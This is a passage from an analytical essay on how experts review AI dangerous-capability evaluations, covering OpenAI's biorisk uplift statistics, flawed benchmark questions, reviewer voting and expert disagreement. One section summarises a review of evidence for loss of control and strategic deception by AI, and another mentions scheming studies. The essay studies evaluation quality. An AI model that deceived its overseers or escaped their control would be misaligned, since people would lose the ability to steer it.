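The psychologist Gary Marcus, who has reviewed papers for scientific journals for more than 30 years, argued that OpenAI used the wrong test when it corrected for multiple comparisons. That correction is meant for researchers who try many comparisons with no clear hypothesis and report whichever one succeeds. OpenAI's obvious question from the start was whether people are more accurate with the model than without it. OpenAI itself acknowledged in a footnote that the difference would have been significant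 if it had tested only total accuracy.

Marcus seems right about the main point, but two of his supporting arguments are weaker. He noted that on all five tasks, more experts reached a high score with GPT-4 than without it, and compared this to five coins all landing tails, a 1-in-32 chance. But the same 50 experts did all five tasks, so the results aren't independent like coin tosses. If the GPT-4 group happened to include better biologists, it would tend to lead on every task. He also stressed that on one task, four of the 25 experts with GPT-4 reached the high score, compared with one of the 25 without it. If those five successes had been spread at random among the 50 experts, the GPT-4 group would have had at least four of them about 17% of the time.

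OpenAI does not appear to have replied to Marcus directly, though it had anticipated part of his criticism. It wrote that standard statistical methods guard mainly against false positives, while false negatives may be much more harmful in tests of whether a model is dangerous. It also took the results as a sign that the model may help experts find information. So the problem was more a poor choice of headline result than a mistake that nobody at OpenAI could see. Registering a single primary outcome in advance, as Hong and colleagues did for their laboratory trial, would have avoided most of the argument.

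The choice still misled people. The title of one forum post, *OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs on viability*, changed "not significant" to "no effect", though the writer mentioned the small sample and later added Marcus's objection.

### Errors that take both kinds of knowledge

Statistics could show that GPT-4 probably helped the experts, but not whether an increase of 0.88 points out of ten is dangerous. OpenAI said it did not know how large an increase would be meaningful. Judging that requires knowledge of what stops people from building weapons, and even the biosecurity specialists had not agreed on a figure.

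The scoring rule in the same study is harder to judge with only one kind of knowledge. Participants who missed an early step got no credit for more advanced steps, even correct ones. OpenAI reasoned that failing a basic step would in practice prevent later success, which makes sense to a biologist. Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, objected that someone who made one early error and got everything else right would score about the same as someone who got nothing right. This discards information and can hide a real difference between the groups. The rule is better suited to testing whether a person could do the whole job unaided than to measuring how much the model helped, and choosing between those aims requires a threat model as well as statistics.

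Critics can also make mistakes when they know less about a study than its designers do. Walsh's criticism that OpenAI used a single threat scenario seems to conflict with OpenAI's statement that each task involved a different process and biological agent.

Two cases from earlier sections also needed both kinds of knowledge. Ho and Berg's objection to ProtocolQA's planted errors required knowing how laboratory mistakes happen and what a score is meant to show. Milner and colleagues needed security knowledge to recognise an exploit in a trace and measurement skill to show how much unearned flags inflated the scores.

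A third kind of expertise, knowing how to get good work out of a model, can also matter. Walsh describes a RAND study in which teams of three planned fictional attacks, some with a chatbot and some without. Several teams struggled with the chatbot's safety features, so RAND added a team that was very experienced with language models. That team scored nearly twice as much on average as the comparable teams. One team is very little evidence, but reviewers who know only biology and statistics might not have noticed that the other teams were getting too little from the chatbot.

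### Different expertise or fresh eyes

The table sets out who made and who found each of the main errors.

| Error | Who made it | Who found it | What the finder had to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous questions in BioEVAL | Bioengineers, who also reviewed them | Bioengineers from 17 groups | Bioengineering, with models' scores as a guide to where to look |
| Wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam | Specialist contributors | FutureHouse | The chemistry and biology literature |
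| No internet-only group | Biosecurity researchers | Outside critics | How to design an experiment |
| An overly strict correction | OpenAI | Marcus, and OpenAI's own footnote | Statistics |
| Unrealistic planted errors in ProtocolQA | The designers of LAB-Bench | Ho and Berg | Laboratory practice and test design |
| Flags recovered without a demonstrated exploit | The designers of cyber benchmarks | Milner and colleagues | Security and scoring |

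These cases support the claim less strongly than they first seem to. In nearly every row, whoever found the problem was an outsider with relevant knowledge, so independence may explain as much as expertise does. In the BioEVAL audit, the people who found the errors had the same kind of training as those who made them. The audit differed in having experts from many groups look at the same questions, with the models' scores indicating which were most suspicious.

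The reviewers' instructions also mattered. The reviewers of Humanity's Last Exam could presumably have found many of the wrong answers if the organisers had told them to check and given them an hour per question. Adding a statistician to that review would have helped only if the statistician had noticed the selection problem or insisted on a proper check of the answers.

Researchers may also know about a flaw and leave it in. Mayne writes in *AI Safety Researchers Should Care About Eval Quality* that when AISI criticised studies of AI scheming for lacking control conditions and clear definitions, some people responded that researchers had known about such problems for years. If so, better incentives or more time might help more than another specialist.

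None of these audits and critiques is a controlled comparison of review teams, which would give the same flawed evaluations to domain experts, measurement specialists and mixed teams of equal size, then count the flaws each team found. The closest result comes from Humanity's Last Exam, where the share of biology, chemistry and health questions flagged rises from 18% to 25% if one dissenting expert is enough to flag a question. That result compares ways of combining reviewers' opinions, not kinds of expertise. The cases are also a biased sample, because people write about reviews that failed and not about those in which a single domain expert caught every flaw.

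The evidence therefore supports a modest version of the claim. Some errors take domain knowledge to find, others take measurement skill, and reviewers with only one kind of expertise have missed serious errors. We don't know how often a mixed team would have done better.

### How reviewers reach a verdict

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) uses a scoring rubric to review 19 studies on loss of control, in which developers can no longer reliably predict or steer an AI system. Each study provides evidence about one or more of eight properties, such as strategic deception, that might contribute to loss of control.

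The rubric adapts the framework of Salaudeen and colleagues. Three of the paper's authors separately rated the construct, content and external validity of each study's evidence, working from a fixed list of questions about what could undermine it. Each rating was "reasonable", "caution" or "insufficient", and the majority decided. The three ratings then determined how much weight the study could carry:

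- If any rating was "insufficient", the evidence was speculative.
- If most were "caution", the evidence made the property weakly plausible or weakly implausible, depending on what the study had found.
- If most were "reasonable", the property became highly plausible or highly implausible.

No study made a property highly plausible, and only one made a property highly implausible. Weak external validity was the most common problem. Uuk and colleagues rated the overall evidence for loss of control "weakly plausible". They stress that this rating describes the quality of the evidence and is not an estimate of probability.

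The fixed questions are the best part of this procedure because they make every reviewer consider external validity and let readers see which weakness led to a low rating. STREAM does something similar for what developers disclose in model reports.

A rubric still leaves much to judgement. Uuk and colleagues rated situational awareness, roughly a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, "weakly implausible". This rating reflects the raters' strictness almost as much as it reflects the models, because stricter scoring would have made it "highly implausible" and more generous scoring could have made it "weakly plausible".

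Majority voting is a more serious problem for a mixed team. It works well if the reviewers are about equally good at spotting a flaw. If three reviewers are each independently right 70% of the time, their majority verdict will be right about 78% of the time. But suppose spotting a flaw requires knowledge of virology, and the one virologist has a 90% chance of spotting it while the other two reviewers each have a 20% chance. A majority will then spot it only about 33% of the time, because the virologist usually gets outvoted. At least one of the three will spot it about 94% of the time.

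Acting on every objection would also be a mistake, because some objections are wrong. The *Nature* paper describes a better arrangement for Humanity's Last Exam, in which the organisers passed each suspected error between the auditors and the question's author until they agreed. The reviewer who knows about the decades-old paper can then try to persuade the others. In *HLE-Verified* (2026), a later project to correct the exam, two independent teams of experts proposed repairs to each flawed but fixable question, and further experts settled the final version. The project repaired 1,143 questions this way, though a repair could mean fixing the wording or the explanation as well as the answer.

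Reviewing a company's own risk assessment also requires access to internal data. In November 2026, METR published a review of Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that Anthropic had understated how much its AI progress was accelerating. METR had also used internal company data for a separate study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. An outside statistician with only the published report could have questioned its reasoning, but would have struggled to show that the acceleration was greater than Anthropic had said. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers have to trust METR's judgement on some of the most important points.

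### Scarce experts who disagree

Even well-chosen experts often disagree. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton tested how well AI models judge research by asking them to choose the better AI safety proposal in each of 92 pairs. They estimated that humans would match the experts' choices 77% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, so experts share some standards but would still disagree on nearly one pair in four. Agreement about the validity of an evaluation might be higher or lower than agreement about research proposals. On the easiest BioEVAL questions, which every model had answered correctly, 22% of the auditors' votes were still for a change.

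This disagreement makes a single expert's verdict hard to interpret. If one biologist calls a test unrealistic, a developer can probably find another who disagrees. The disagreement also slightly weakens the case for mixed teams, since two reviewers may reach different conclusions for reasons unrelated to their fields.

Agreement among reviewers can also mislead, because experts with the same training may share a mistaken belief. Suppose each of five reviewers has a 30% chance of missing an error. If their misses are independent, all five will miss it only about 0.2% of the time. But if one error in ten involves something they were all taught wrongly, all five will miss about 10% of errors, and adding a sixth reviewer from the same field will hardly help. A reviewer from another field might expose the error by asking a naive question, but might also take the experts' word for it.

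Reviews on this scale are also expensive. The BioEVAL auditors cast nearly six votes per question, so covering all 380 multiple-choice questions at that rate would take about 2,200 votes. According to Walsh, OpenAI paid the experts in its 2024 study $100 an hour. Qualified reviewers can be scarce too. A test of rare virological knowledge may have only a handful in the world, and some of them may have written the questions.

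AI models could make up for part of this shortage. FutureHouse used AI analysis to help find wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam, where people can check each suspected error against the literature. Models are much less reliable for open-ended judgements of quality. The best model in *TASTE* agreed with the experts on 60% of 92 pairs, with a margin of error of about ten points, so it may have been little better than chance. When Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models in November 2026, in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, two scored near chance and one scored below it.

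A developer with few experts can still assign them the questions most likely to be faulty. The BioEVAL audit suggests starting with those that almost every model gets wrong, which a computer can list in seconds. This would catch many faulty questions with little expert time, but it would miss those where the official answer is wrong and the models have learned the same mistake.
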